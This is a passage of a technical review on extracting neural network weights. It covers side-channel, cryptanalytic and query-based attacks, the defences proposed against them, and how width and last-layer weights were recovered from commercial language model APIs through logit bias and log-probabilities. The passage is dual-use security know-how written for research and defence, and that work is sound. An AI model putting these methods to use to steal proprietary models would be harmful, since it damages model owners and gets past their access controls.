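Although the average error after 20 steps is low, some estimates are useless. In the one neuron whose parameters the study prints in full, no weight exceeds 0.29, so an error of 4.5 would be far larger than any of them. Searching for more than about 30 steps did not improve the estimates further. Spielman and colleagues suspect numerical problems in neurons with very small weights, or a mix of very small and very large ones. Adding three equations per neuron reduced the largest error at 25 steps by 28%.

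To find the sign of a weight, the attacker kept multiplying an input by ten until the neuron hit the upper or lower threshold.

### Thirty-five equations and no signs

The second target was the multiplication network with layers of four and eight sigmoid neurons. It ran on TensorFlow Lite, whose implementation of the sigmoid returns exactly 1 when the pre-activation is above 16.62 and switches to a simpler formula when it is below −9. Spielman and colleagues used these two cut-offs to recover the first layer with an average error of 0.00004 after 30 search steps.

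In the second layer, the attackers found 35 sets of inputs that put the first neuron on a threshold, but they still couldn't solve for its five unknowns (four weights and a bias). The exponential function's inner thresholds come in pairs, and the instruction counts look the same on both sides of zero, so an equation only narrows the pre-activation to either 1.04 or −1.04. In the first layer, the attackers had avoided this problem by driving neurons to the extremes. The second layer's inputs are four sigmoid outputs between 0 and 1, which leave much less room for that, so the limit on hidden activations did obstruct the attack here.

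An attacker may be able to overcome this obstacle by picking five independent equations, trying all 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, and checking each solution against the other 30 equations. If the equations are accurate and involve thresholds of different sizes, normally only the true solution and its mirror image, with every weight and the bias reversed, should fit. The mirror image is just as good for a copy, since either sign works for a sigmoid neuron. Spielman and colleagues don't report trying this. The method could fail if the 35 equations are too similar or too imprecise, which is possible because all four hidden values depend on just two inputs.

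### Are denser networks more exposed?

Spielman and colleagues suggest that they are. By the earlier estimate for random weights with standard deviation *s*, *n* sigmoid inputs can push a neuron without a bias by about 0.4*ns* in either direction. The table gives the number of inputs needed to reach each threshold:

| Size of threshold | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 1/√*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.7 (exponential overflows) | 220 | 2,200 | 49,000 |
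| 16.6 (TensorFlow Lite's upper cut-off) | 42 | 420 | 1,700 |
| 9 (its lower cut-off) | 23 | 230 | 510 |
| 1.04 (outermost inner threshold) | 3 | 26 | 7 |

Wider layers are more exposed in every column, so the remark is correct. But the size of the weights changes the width needed for the highest threshold by a factor of more than 200, so width alone is a poor guide to whether a network is safe. The figures are optimistic for the attacker, because in an expansive network the attacker may be unable to turn on exactly the inputs with positive weights.

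*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* compares three versions of the same eight-layer image classifier in a simulated power-measurement attack. With random weights between −5 and 5, the hidden values overflowed 16-bit numbers from the fourth layer on. With the usual starting weights, which shrink as the number of inputs grows, the hidden values faded towards zero. In both cases extraction failed completely by the fifth layer, but it worked much deeper into the trained version. An owner who tested the network only before training could therefore overestimate its resistance to extraction.

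### Thresholds near zero

The exponential function's instruction count changes at six thresholds between about −1.04 and 1.04, which removes most of the protection that a bounded activation function seems to offer. Even if the weights shrink as 1/√*n*, about seven sigmoid inputs are enough to reach the outermost thresholds. A sigmoid neuron also responds most strongly around zero, so a neuron that contributes much to the network's output is likely to cross at least one threshold. Spielman and colleagues look for the thresholds by changing one input in steps and watching for a change in the instruction count. This takes longer than a binary search, and steps that are too large can miss a narrow range.

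A bias can restore a neuron's protection against extraction. For example, a neuron with four sigmoid inputs, weights of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and a bias of 4 always has a pre-activation between 2 and 6. That range contains no thresholds, so every input produces the same instruction count. The attacker learns only that the pre-activation stays between the nearest thresholds, 1.04 and 16.6. The weights still affect the network, though, because the neuron's output varies between 0.88 and 0.998.

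A copy could replace this neuron with the constant 0.94 and be wrong about its output by at most 0.06. Spielman and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can also see the network's outputs could hold the recovered weights fixed and train the rest. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* tested a similar method on three image classifiers, keeping the early layers that its simulated attack had recovered and retraining the later ones. The more layers the attack had recovered, the fewer labelled images the copy needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy.

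### Code that takes the same path for every input

Owners don't have to rely on biases. Programmers can remove the leak by writing activation functions that execute the same instructions and access the same memory for every input, as cryptographers already do for their own software. The attacker then sees no thresholds, however far they can push the neuron. Spielman and colleagues examined several widely used libraries and found that some already behave this way, though not because anyone planned it:

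| Library | ReLU | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, without compiler optimisation | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro in SGX, default settings | safe | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite | safe | safe | safe |
| TensorFlow on ordinary processors | safe | safe | safe |
| PyTorch | safe | leaks | safe on some processors |

"Safe" here means only that no memory accesses were found to depend on the input. The safe versions mostly use instructions that process several numbers at once, and such code runs fastest without branches. In TensorFlow Lite Micro, a compiler setting determines whether ReLU leaks. PyTorch's softmax first checks which features the processor supports, and inside an SGX enclave the operating system, which the attacker controls, supplies the result.

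Other defences make the attack slower or less complete. A service that normalises its inputs or rounds them coarsely would stop the attacker from sending huge numbers, but the slower search near zero could still recover some weights. Intel has added an optional feature that prevents the precise instruction counting used in the study, but according to Spielman and colleagues, the feature doesn't stop all leakage through memory accesses.

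### Electromagnetic leaks from a constant-time ReLU

Code that takes the same path for every input can still leak information to someone who holds the device. Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues (2024), in *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*, attacked a small processor whose ReLU always executes the same instructions. The ReLU combines the pre-activation with a 32-bit mask, which is all ones if the neuron is active and all zeros if it isn't. The processor emits a different electromagnetic signal for each mask value. By sorting the recorded signals into two groups, the attacker can tell whether two inputs leave a neuron in the same state.

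The rest of the attack resembles those that use outputs. A binary search between two inputs that put a neuron in different states finds a critical point, and enough critical points give the neuron's signature. But here the attacker already knows which neuron each point belongs to. The leak also splits the network into linear parts at every ReLU, so the attack can handle pooling and convolutional layers between ReLUs. To find the signs, Coqueret and colleagues match the two groups of signals across all neurons in a layer. They then guess once per layer which group is active and check the guess with the equations for the next layer.

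The attack extracted a fully connected image classifier with 1.7 million parameters using about 67 million queries, and the copy's label matched the original's on 93.2% of test images. For a shortened MobileNet, a convolutional network with 5,234 parameters, it used about 460,000 queries and reached 88.4% agreement. Most of the disagreement in the MobileNet came from the last layer, which has no ReLU to observe. Giving the copy the true last layer raised agreement to 99.6%.

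These complete extractions assume that a single measurement always reveals a neuron's state correctly. In the physical experiment, a single measurement was right only 85.9% of the time. A majority vote over 13 measurements would raise this above 99.9%, according to Coqueret and colleagues. At exactly 99.9%, hundreds of these votes would still be wrong in the MobileNet attack, which would take about six million measurements.

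Limits on hidden activations made deep layers harder to attack. In the classifier with four hidden layers that Carlini and colleagues had used, attacking an ordinary neuron took about 19,000 queries in the first layer and 51,000 in the fourth. Neurons that rarely switch between active and inactive, or that have an input that is zero at almost all of their critical points, took about 33,000 queries in the first layer and 417,000 in the fourth. Coqueret and colleagues attribute the increase to the earlier ReLUs, which restrict the values an attacker can send into later layers. They treat a neuron that is always active as part of the next layer, much as Ito and colleagues later did using only labels, and they set one that is always inactive to zero.

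### An attacker who sees every hidden value

If limits on hidden activations protect a network by themselves, they should still do so when the attacker can read every neuron's output exactly. Jiang, Potluri and Ho simulated this case in *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023). Their attacker misuses a scan chain, a circuit for reading a chip's internal registers during testing. The networks use sigmoid neurons, so the attacker can invert each output to get the pre-activation and then solve linear equations for the weights.

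In a digit classifier with hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 neurons, each neuron in the third hidden layer has 65 unknowns, made up of 64 weights and a bias. But 785 random inputs produced only 46 independent equations, so the attacker's observations fitted many sets of weights. Most neurons in the deeper layers were saturated, with outputs so close to 0 or 1 that different inputs gave almost the same hidden values.

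The attack chose the solution with the smallest weights, and the copy classified 97.21% of test digits correctly, the same as the original. Jiang and colleagues compared the outputs of one third-layer neuron in detail, and most of the errors on test digits were below 10⁻⁹. Saturation hid the exact weights from an attacker with a perfect view of the hidden layers, but it did not stop the attacker from copying the network's accuracy. An attacker may still be able to recover the exact weights by using smaller inputs, which keep the early neurons out of saturation and, as Jiang and colleagues note, usually give more independent equations.

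### Power measurements and depth

Correlation power analysis recovers weights from a processor's power use and doesn't need thresholds. As the processor computes a neuron's weighted sum, it adds one product at a time to a running total, and its power use depends partly on how many bits change. The attacker tries many possible values for a weight, predicts the bit changes for each, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the measurements over many inputs. If the hidden value that multiplies the weight is always zero, the predictions are the same for every candidate, and if it varies only a little, the candidates are hard to tell apart.

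*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* simulates this attack without any measurement noise. The table gives the number of measurements, each covering one run of the network, that the copy needed to match the original's accuracy:

| Image classifier | Layers | Weights | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

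The number of measurements the attack needs grows much faster with depth than with the number of weights, because hidden values vary less in deeper layers. The same attack on the AES cipher, which deliberately scrambles its data, needs fewer than ten measurements. Attackers can recover some of the lost variation by using photographs like those the network was trained on, which work better than random noise in deep layers. In a convolutional layer, they can also choose the image position where the relevant hidden value varies most.

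The attack did not recover the exact weights even for the small network, where some errors remained after 150,000 noise-free measurements. Rounding caused many of these errors. In VGG-11, the attack also couldn't recover weights attached to hidden values that were always zero, but the copy still reached the original's 92.78% accuracy without them.

Noise in real measurements seems to be a much bigger obstacle than limited hidden values. With a realistic amount of noise, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* needed more than ten million measurements for the first layer alone, where the attacker controls the input directly. Better measurement techniques can reduce this number. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted weights from a physical graphics chip's Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in large models. They modelled the energy use of 32 parallel threads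 together and combined several computations that share a weight. Their target had two convolutional layers with 8-bit weights.

### How little is known about large models

None of these attacks recovered a complete large language model. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* surveys earlier physical attacks on edge devices and reports that none had extracted every layer of a trained network of realistic depth. Spielman and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Their results can't show whether a wide transformer would expose more weights than their four-neuron layer did, because its activation code, normalisation and trained weights would all differ.

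An attacker may not need the whole model. Horvath and colleagues point out that many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and only these are secret. They also detected electromagnetic leakage through glass, one metre from a graphics card running a language model, but they call their analysis exploratory. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses electromagnetic signals from language models on small devices to recover users' prompts and the models' answers, not the weights.

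## Networks modified on purpose to resist extraction

Constant-time code closes a leak without changing what the network computes. Owners can also change the network itself, so that queries reveal less about its weights. Researchers have tried shaping the weights during training, inserting extra layers, and restricting the values that enter or leave the network. The support for these protections varies a lot:

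| Protection | What it should disrupt | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training neurons to be similar | telling neurons apart | withstood an existing attack, but a modified one recovers the protected layer's signatures |
| Small added layers | sorting critical points by layer | no test against an extraction attack |
| Filters around a cipher built as a network | queries that aren't bit strings | a proof for exact arithmetic, but an attack works in floating point |
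| Rounded outputs | measurements over tiny steps | stops the original attack, but a modified one gets past fine rounding |

### Training neurons to resemble one another

Attacks on ReLU networks find a neuron's signature at inputs where only that neuron switches. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, tried to make such inputs rare by adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2 .$$

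The first term measures error on the task. The second, weighted by λ, adds up the squared differences between the incoming weights of chosen pairs of neurons in the same layer. The penalty deliberately constrains hidden activations, because the activations of neurons with similar weights rise and fall together. Kurian and Aysu suggest that protecting the first layer is enough, since an attacker who gets that layer wrong can't solve the next.

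Suppose two nearly identical neurons have incoming weights (2, 1) and (2.1, 1), and outgoing weights 3 and 2. If both switch during one measurement, the attacker sees 3 · (2, 1) + 2 · (2.1, 1) = (10.2, 5). That gives the signature (2.04, 1), which belongs to neither neuron. Identical neurons would offer no protection, because the sum would give the correct signature and the attacker could merge them into one.

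Kurian and Aysu estimate an attack's chance of success as the share of inputs on which two neurons are in different states. For example, two neurons with weights (1, 2) and (1.2, 2) and no biases switch states along the lines *x*₂ = −0.5*x*₁ and *x*₂ = −0.6*x*₁. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the area between these lines is 2.5% of the input square. For larger networks, Kurian and Aysu calculate an upper bound on this share for the least similar pair of neurons in a layer. In a digit network with eight hidden layers, the bound fell from 0.74 to 0.0017.

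They tested the training method on networks with 784 inputs and one output. These are the results for MNIST digits:

| Hidden layers | Extraction time without protection | Accuracy without protection | Change with protection (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 neurons | 14 minutes | 70.3% | −0.32 |
| 2 of 16 | 23 minutes | 74.4% | +0.74 |
| 2 of 32 | 48 minutes | 86.4% | +0.83 |
| 2 of 64 | 1.8 hours | 91.4% | −0.37 |
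| 3 of 16 | 46 minutes | 84.9% | +0.43 |
| 8 of 16 | 3.1 hours | 88.7% | −0.92 |

The attack did not succeed against any protected network within 48 hours, and the protection adds no computation when the network runs. But the unprotected networks were poor digit classifiers, so it is unknown how much accuracy a good one would lose if protected. The attack times probably cover only the first layer, because Kurian and Aysu list 12,560 parameters for every network with layers of 16 neurons, whatever its depth, which is the number in the first layer alone.

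Some of the apparent similarity may come from smaller weights, because halving every weight cuts the penalty by three quarters but leaves every signature unchanged. In the eight-layer network, the range of the first layer's weights shrank from about ±2.5 to about ±0.2.

Kurian and Aysu didn't test their protection against an attacker who had adapted to it. They acknowledge that it doesn't improve theoretical security, since the attack still takes polynomial time. In their university's announcement (NC State, 2025), Aysu said that people trying to get around security measures eventually find a way.

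### How a modified attack separates similar neurons

In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that similar neurons rarely switch together during the attack's measurements. If neuron A has its usual bias of −1 and its near-twin has a bias of −1.2, the twin's pre-activation is −0.15 at A's critical point (0.5, 0). Raising *x*₁ by 0.1 adds 0.21 and switches the twin on, but raising it by 0.01 adds only 0.021, so A switches alone. Because the attacker chooses the step size and searches for critical points, the share of random inputs that separates two neurons is a poor predictor of the attacker's chances.

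Wu and colleagues took measurements in 1,571 directions around each critical point of six protected networks. With steps of about 0.00003 or less, no measurement switched two first-layer neurons. With steps of 0.0001, 15 of 301,632 measurements in one network switched two, and none did in the other five networks.

The older attack failed for a different reason. It assigned two measurements to the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios agreed, and with 784 inputs, ten matching ratios were enough, even if the rest differed. A single false match could merge two whole groups. In the protected networks with two hidden layers, false matches merged all the first-layer neurons into one group, while unprotected networks of the same shapes had no false matches.

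The attack keeps collecting critical points until it has as many groups of them as there are neurons. With the groups merged, it could probably have run far beyond 48 hours without succeeding, so the time limit didn't measure how well the weights were hidden.

Wu and colleagues changed only the matching rule. For each pair of measurements, they found the single scale factor that best aligned all the weights, then checked whether the weights and the bias agreed under that factor. This raised the share of first-layer signatures recovered from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with relative errors of at most about 2 · 10⁻⁷. Recovery took between 27 and 200 critical points per network.

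Their experiments recover only the first layer's signatures, so they don't show a complete extraction. Similar neurons may still make signs harder to recover, since Foerster and colleagues found that the neuron wiggle often fails on such neurons. But the first layers in these tests are much narrower than the input, so an attacker may be able to solve for all the signs together. The attack in Duan and Tang's *Geometric Critical Point Screening* (2026) may also get around the protection, because it extracts signatures without the grouping step, which they present as a gain in efficiency.

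### Adding layers that create extra kinks

*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga, 2020) proposes inserting small convolutional networks between the layers of the original network. Each insert passes on its input almost unchanged, but its ReLUs add kinks to the function the network computes. An attacker must distinguish these from the original kinks and recover more layers.

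An insert that copies its input perfectly may offer no protection. Training can produce a large bias that keeps every value positive, so that no ReLU switches, and a later bias that removes the shift. The attacker then sees no new kinks and can ignore the added layers. To prevent this, Chabanne and colleagues train each insert to add a fixed random offset to every value, but keep its biases near zero or remove them. Without useful biases, the insert can't produce a constant offset, so it has to distort different inputs differently, which makes the new kinks cut across the old ones.

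Chabanne and colleagues tested inserts of four convolutional layers in LeNet, which classified 98.78% of MNIST digits correctly without them. An insert acting on 256 values after the second convolutional layer reduced accuracy to between 98.50% and 98.70%. A version of LeNet with batch normalisation was 99.11% accurate without an insert. With inserts acting on the whole output of its first layer, accuracy ranged from 93.33% to 99.18%, depending on the design. Every insert also adds computation to each query.

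The LeNet experiments tested the inserts with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that make a classifier give the wrong answer, and didn't include an extraction attack. Depending on the insert, between 9% and 52% of the examples that fooled the original network no longer fooled the protected one. The inserts therefore changed the boundaries between classes, but an attacker might recover the changed network just as easily. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classes the method as parameter obfuscation and attributes strong protection to that group, but the LeNet experiments don't support a claim that strong.

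Later attacks have weakened the case for inserts. Liu and colleagues extracted narrow networks with eight hidden layers, and others have attacked convolutional networks of unknown architecture, so adding a few convolutional layers is no longer an obvious barrier. An attacker who recovers the inserts and the rest of the network gets a copy as accurate as the protected original.

Chabanne and colleagues suggest that a server could swap the inserts between queries. Two almost identical inputs would then pass through different layers, which would add random error to the small differences the attacker measures. The attacker might reduce this error by repeating queries and averaging the answers. *Parasite* applies changing inserts to the input to protect against electromagnetic side channels, and supports the idea with simulations.

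### Ciphers built as ReLU networks

Owners can get much stronger guarantees if they design the function themselves. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026) describes ciphers built as ReLU networks. A developer might use these to let a larger network decrypt its input or check that a user has permission.

Ciphers combine message bits with secret key bits through an operation called XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. ReLU neurons can compute it as

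$$\mathrm{XOR}(x, k) = \max(0,\, x-k) + \max(0,\, k-x) = |x-k| .$$

This is correct for bits, but an attacker can also send 0.1 and −0.1. If the key bit *k* is 0, both inputs give 0.1, so the encrypted outputs are identical. If *k* is 1, they give 0.9 and 1.1, and the outputs usually differ. Bit strings never produce such values in the hidden layers, so the cipher's designers never had to consider them.

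Gerault and colleagues used real-valued inputs to recover the key of full AES-128 in every trial, with effort that grows only linearly. *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kim, 2026) reports the same success rate over 1,000 random keys, including for the versions of AES with longer keys.

Clipping each input to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't protect AES, although it protected the secret string in the earlier example. Fractions can still enter the network, and small changes in them affect the output in ways that depend on the key. Gerault and colleagues broke the clipped version just as reliably.

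Their secure version surrounds the cipher with two filters. Shamir, one of the four researchers, describes them in slides for a talk. The first filter turns almost every real number into a bit:

$$S(x) = 3\Big[\max\big(0,\, x-\tfrac13\big) - \max\big(0,\, x-\tfrac23\big)\Big] .$$

It gives 0 for inputs up to ⅓ and 1 for inputs from ⅔ upwards. Inputs in between still give fractions, so a second filter detects them. With its height scaled to 1, it is

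$$M(x) = 3\sum_i \Big[\max(0, x_i) - \max\big(0, x_i-\tfrac13\big) - \max\big(0, x_i-\tfrac23\big) + \max(0, x_i-1)\Big] .$$

*M* is zero if every input is a bit, and at least 1 if any input lies between ⅓ and ⅔. The network applies *S* to the inputs, runs the cipher *f*, applies *S* again to keep each output between 0 and 1, and subtracts *M*:

$$y_j = \max\big(0,\; S(f_j(S(x))) - M(x)\big) .$$

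Suppose the cipher has a single input bit. Sending 0.5 makes *M* equal to 1, so the output is 0 whatever the key is. Sending 0.2 makes the cipher process the bit 0 and reduces its answer by 0.6. The attacker then sees 0.4 if the answer was 1 and 0 if it was 0. This reveals only the cipher's answer to 0, which the attacker could have learned by sending 0.

According to the proof, real-valued queries reveal nothing about the key that bit strings don't, even to an attacker who knows exactly how the filters work. The construction has the same form as the one in the hardness proof by Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, which also forces the output to zero when an input isn't clearly a bit.

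The filters add a constant number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs. For AES, which has 128 inputs and 128 outputs, they add roughly 900 neurons. In Shamir's straightforward design, one type of lookup table alone takes 16,384 neurons in each round of the cipher.

### A proof that fails in floating point

The proof assumes exact real numbers, which computers can't provide. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the first filter fails to turn into a bit. They used it to recover the protected network's first-round key in 128 queries, and for AES-128 that is the whole key. They found such a value in all four number formats they tested, from 16 to 64 bits, so more precision doesn't remove the weakness.

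Rounding could cause this. Suppose a network evaluates *S* as written above in 32-bit arithmetic, and the attacker sends 4,194,304. Just below this number, the format can only represent multiples of 0.25, so subtracting ⅓ and ⅔ gives 4,194,303.75 and 4,194,303.25. These differ by 0.5 instead of ⅓, so *S* comes out as 1.5 instead of 1. *M* is still zero, so nothing blocks the output. The proof depends on this hidden value being unreachable, which is true in theory but fails here because of rounding.

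Kim and Lee block their own attack with a clamp that keeps every finite input between 0 and 1 before the filter rounds it. The original proof still holds with the clamp, but nobody has yet proved that the whole construction is secure in finite precision.

Kim and Lee also disagree with Kim about how much of the key an attacker can recover from unprotected networks. Kim claims to recover complete keys of all three AES lengths with a number of queries proportional to the number of rounds. Kim and Lee write that known attacks recover only the first round's key, and they needed about 2³⁹ queries to recover the second round's key for AES-256. Kim may be assuming more direct access to the later rounds, since he attributes the weakness to exposing the layer that mixes in the key.

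### Why the proof doesn't cover trained networks

The filters reduce real-valued queries to bit strings, and the cipher protects the key against bit-string queries. Cryptographers designed AES so that an attacker who chooses any number of messages still learns nothing useful about the key. Carlini and colleagues point out that developers, by contrast, design neural networks mainly to be accurate. If an owner put the same filters around an image classifier, an attacker could still send permitted images and learn from the answers. The filters would also turn every shade of grey into black, white or an invalid input, which would ruin many classifiers.

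Ito and colleagues explain the difference between block ciphers and ReLU networks by how each responds to small changes in its input. Changing a single input bit of a block cipher substantially changes what its non-linear parts do, whereas a small change to the input of a ReLU network usually leaves the same neurons active. The network's output therefore changes linearly, and the attacker can measure that change.

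Shamir says that attempts to train a network to compute AES from examples have always failed, because the network memorises the examples without learning to encrypt new messages. The secure network's weights were therefore set by hand.

### Restricting the inputs

Owners of trained networks can still limit their inputs. Clipping keeps out huge values but allows arbitrarily small steps within the permitted range. Normalisation, which rescales each input to a standard average and size, also removes extreme values. But an attacker who knows the formula can choose inputs that are already normalised and measure the network's responses, varying everything except the average and overall size.

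Quantisation restricts inputs to certain values, such as the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step is about 0.004, so the attacker can no longer get close to a critical point. This could make similarity training more useful. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, steps of 0.001 switched several first-layer neurons in 3.4% of measurements in the widest network, and steps of 0.0001 did so in none. Steps of 0.004 would probably do so more often. Wu and colleagues didn't test quantisation with similarity training, and their attacker could send any real number.

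All three restrictions also reduce what the attacker has to copy, because customers can't send the excluded inputs either.

Quantising the weights is much less effective. Noman and colleagues found that the original attack by Carlini and colleagues still worked almost perfectly on weights rounded to 16 bits, and broke down only at 8 bits. A network with rounded weights is still piecewise linear, so the attacker can extract the rounded weights.

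### Rounding the outputs

Rounding the outputs hides the tiny differences that the original attack measures. Noman and colleagues modified the attack to use larger steps. Suppose the output rises by 3 for each unit of input, and the service rounds it to multiples of 0.01. A step of 0.0001 changes the exact output by 0.0003, which usually disappears in the rounding. A step of 1 changes it by 3, or 300 rounding levels, so the attacker can calculate the slope to within about 0.3%, as long as no neuron switches between the two inputs. The attacker then compares the slopes on either side of a switch to get the neuron's weights.

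They tested the modified attack on six small networks with one hidden layer:

| Outputs rounded to multiples of | Average relative error from rounding | Networks extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³¹ (about 5 · 10⁻¹⁰) | 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 of 6 |
| 2⁻¹⁹ (2 · 10⁻⁶) | – | 6 of 6 |
| 2⁻¹⁷ (8 · 10⁻⁶) | – | 5 of 6 |
| 2⁻¹⁵ (3 · 10⁻⁵) | 5 · 10⁻⁶ | 1 of 6 |
| 2⁻⁷ (0.008) | 0.1% | 0 of 6 |

An extraction counted as successful if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the output, which is a lenient standard. With the finest rounding, the best copies had an error of about 0.01%. With rounding at 2⁻¹⁵, the steps needed to cross enough rounding levels were usually so large that a neuron switched along the way, and more queries didn't help.

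Noman and colleagues conclude that output rounding degrades the network somewhat, because the owner must round more coarsely than tests against the original attack suggest. The degradation is still tiny, at about five parts per million for a step of 2⁻¹⁵. It is less clear whether that step is safe. In a preliminary test on one network with two hidden layers, the modified attack produced copies with errors of about 12% at 2⁻¹⁵ and 11% at 2⁻⁷. The largest network in the study had only about 3,300 parameters, so the safe step for a realistic network could be quite different.

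Hasan and Vassilev's attack on smooth transformer blocks also overcame rounding once they enlarged the step, but they caution that this doesn't rule out rounding as a way to prevent extraction.

Coarser rounding forces the attacker to send more queries. For their largest network, Noman and colleagues used 7.7 million queries with the finest rounding and 48 million at 2⁻⁷, where the attack still failed. They suggest combining rounding with limits on queries or checks for suspicious ones. That could stop an attacker who wants the exact weights, but it would do much less against one who trains a copy, because training a copy takes far fewer queries and would hardly be affected by an output error of 0.1%.

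## What hidden-layer constraints reveal in deployed language models

In commercial language models, a limit on hidden activations has helped attackers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for every token that could come next. It has far more possible tokens than values in its last hidden layer (128,256 and 8,192 in Llama 3 70B, for example). A matrix multiplication with no activation function after it turns those values into logits, so the logits can vary in at most as many independent directions as there are hidden values. An attacker who sees enough outputs can count those directions.

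### Five tokens and two hidden values

Take a model with five tokens and two hidden values, *h*₁ and *h*₂, whose last layer computes

$$z_1 = h_1, \quad z_2 = h_2, \quad z_3 = h_1 + h_2, \quad z_4 = h_1 - h_2, \quad z_5 = 2h_1 + h_2 .$$

The attacker sends three prompts and sees only the last column:

| Prompt | Hidden values | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| first | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 2, 7 |
| second | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1, 4 |
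| third | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 3, 3 |

The third set of logits equals the first minus the second. Any other output is also a weighted sum of the first two, because all outputs lie on one plane in the five-dimensional logit space. The number of independent outputs, called the rank, is 2, the model's hidden width.

The same outputs reveal the last weight matrix *W* up to a linear change of basis. If the attacker writes the first two outputs as the columns of a matrix *Q*, then *Q* = *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the two unknown hidden vectors. The logits alone don't determine which basis the model uses, because replacing *W* with *WG* and every hidden vector *h* with *G*⁻¹*h*, for any invertible matrix *G*, changes no output.

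The narrow layer also restricts which tokens the model can output. Token 1's logit is always the average of those of tokens 3 and 4, so it can never be the highest on its own. If the service always picks the token with the highest logit, no prompt will make it choose token 1, except perhaps in a tie. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) points out that a customer can find such tokens without seeing the weights.

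Rounding pushes real outputs slightly off the subspace, which makes its dimensions harder to count. Attackers therefore compute singular values, which measure how strongly the outputs vary in each independent direction, and look for a sharp drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), and their width estimates were within one of the true value for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

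### The attacks on OpenAI's models

Both groups attacked commercial services in early 2024. The services did not return logits, but OpenAI's gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker can combine these two features to work out how far apart the tokens' logits are. If adding 20 to one token's logit brings it into the top five, with a log-probability 12 higher than that of the originally most likely token, then its logit without the bias must be 8 lower than that token's. Each query can measure four tokens this way, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding the width takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs to measure only slightly more tokens than there are hidden values.

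With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues found the width of five models, and OpenAI confirmed every figure:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

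The weights recovered for ada and babbage had root-mean-square errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, respectively, after the best change of basis. In the tests on open models, randomly initialised weights were off by about 0.02.

Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between indices 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers often choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would have raised the measured width. From that guess they estimated that the model had about 7 billion active parameters. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the widths of its gpt-3.5-turbo models, so the published evidence is not enough to confirm or rule out either estimate.

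The narrow layer also lets an attacker collect outputs for training a copy with fewer queries. In the five-token model, an attacker who has two full outputs can measure *z*₁ and *z*₂ for any new prompt and calculate the other three logits. For a model of width 4,096 with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this method reduces the queries needed for a full output from at least 20,000 to about 800.

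OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. As one defence, Carlini and colleagues propose removing the constraint by splitting the last layer in two, with an activation function between the two parts and more neurons there than the vocabulary has tokens. This would take much more computation, because the new matrix would grow with the square of the vocabulary. Another defence, which takes less computation, adds random numbers to the last hidden vector and extra columns to *W*. This made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768, and the weights in the extra columns were small enough to leave its predictions almost unchanged.

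### What services reveal in 2026

The 2024 attacks no longer work on many commercial services. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) described an OpenAI interface that still let customers bias the logits and see the log-probability of the most likely token. By July 2026, most commercial providers returned only the log-probability of each generated token and no longer let customers bias the logits, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

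Some models seem to return even less. OpenAI's documentation page *Create chat completion* says that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. In two threads on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers report that reasoning models don't provide log-probabilities at all, and one quotes an error message to that effect. These reports don't establish OpenAI's policy.

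Ellis and colleagues show that one log-probability per token can still be enough to estimate the width. They send prompts made of unusual character sequences, such as emoji and Braille, which make the model spread its probability over many possible next tokens. They sample each prompt many times, until a large set of tokens has appeared at least once after every prompt. The log-probabilities of those tokens form a table whose singular values indicate the width, as before. The time the model takes to produce its first token then gives a rough estimate of its depth and total size.

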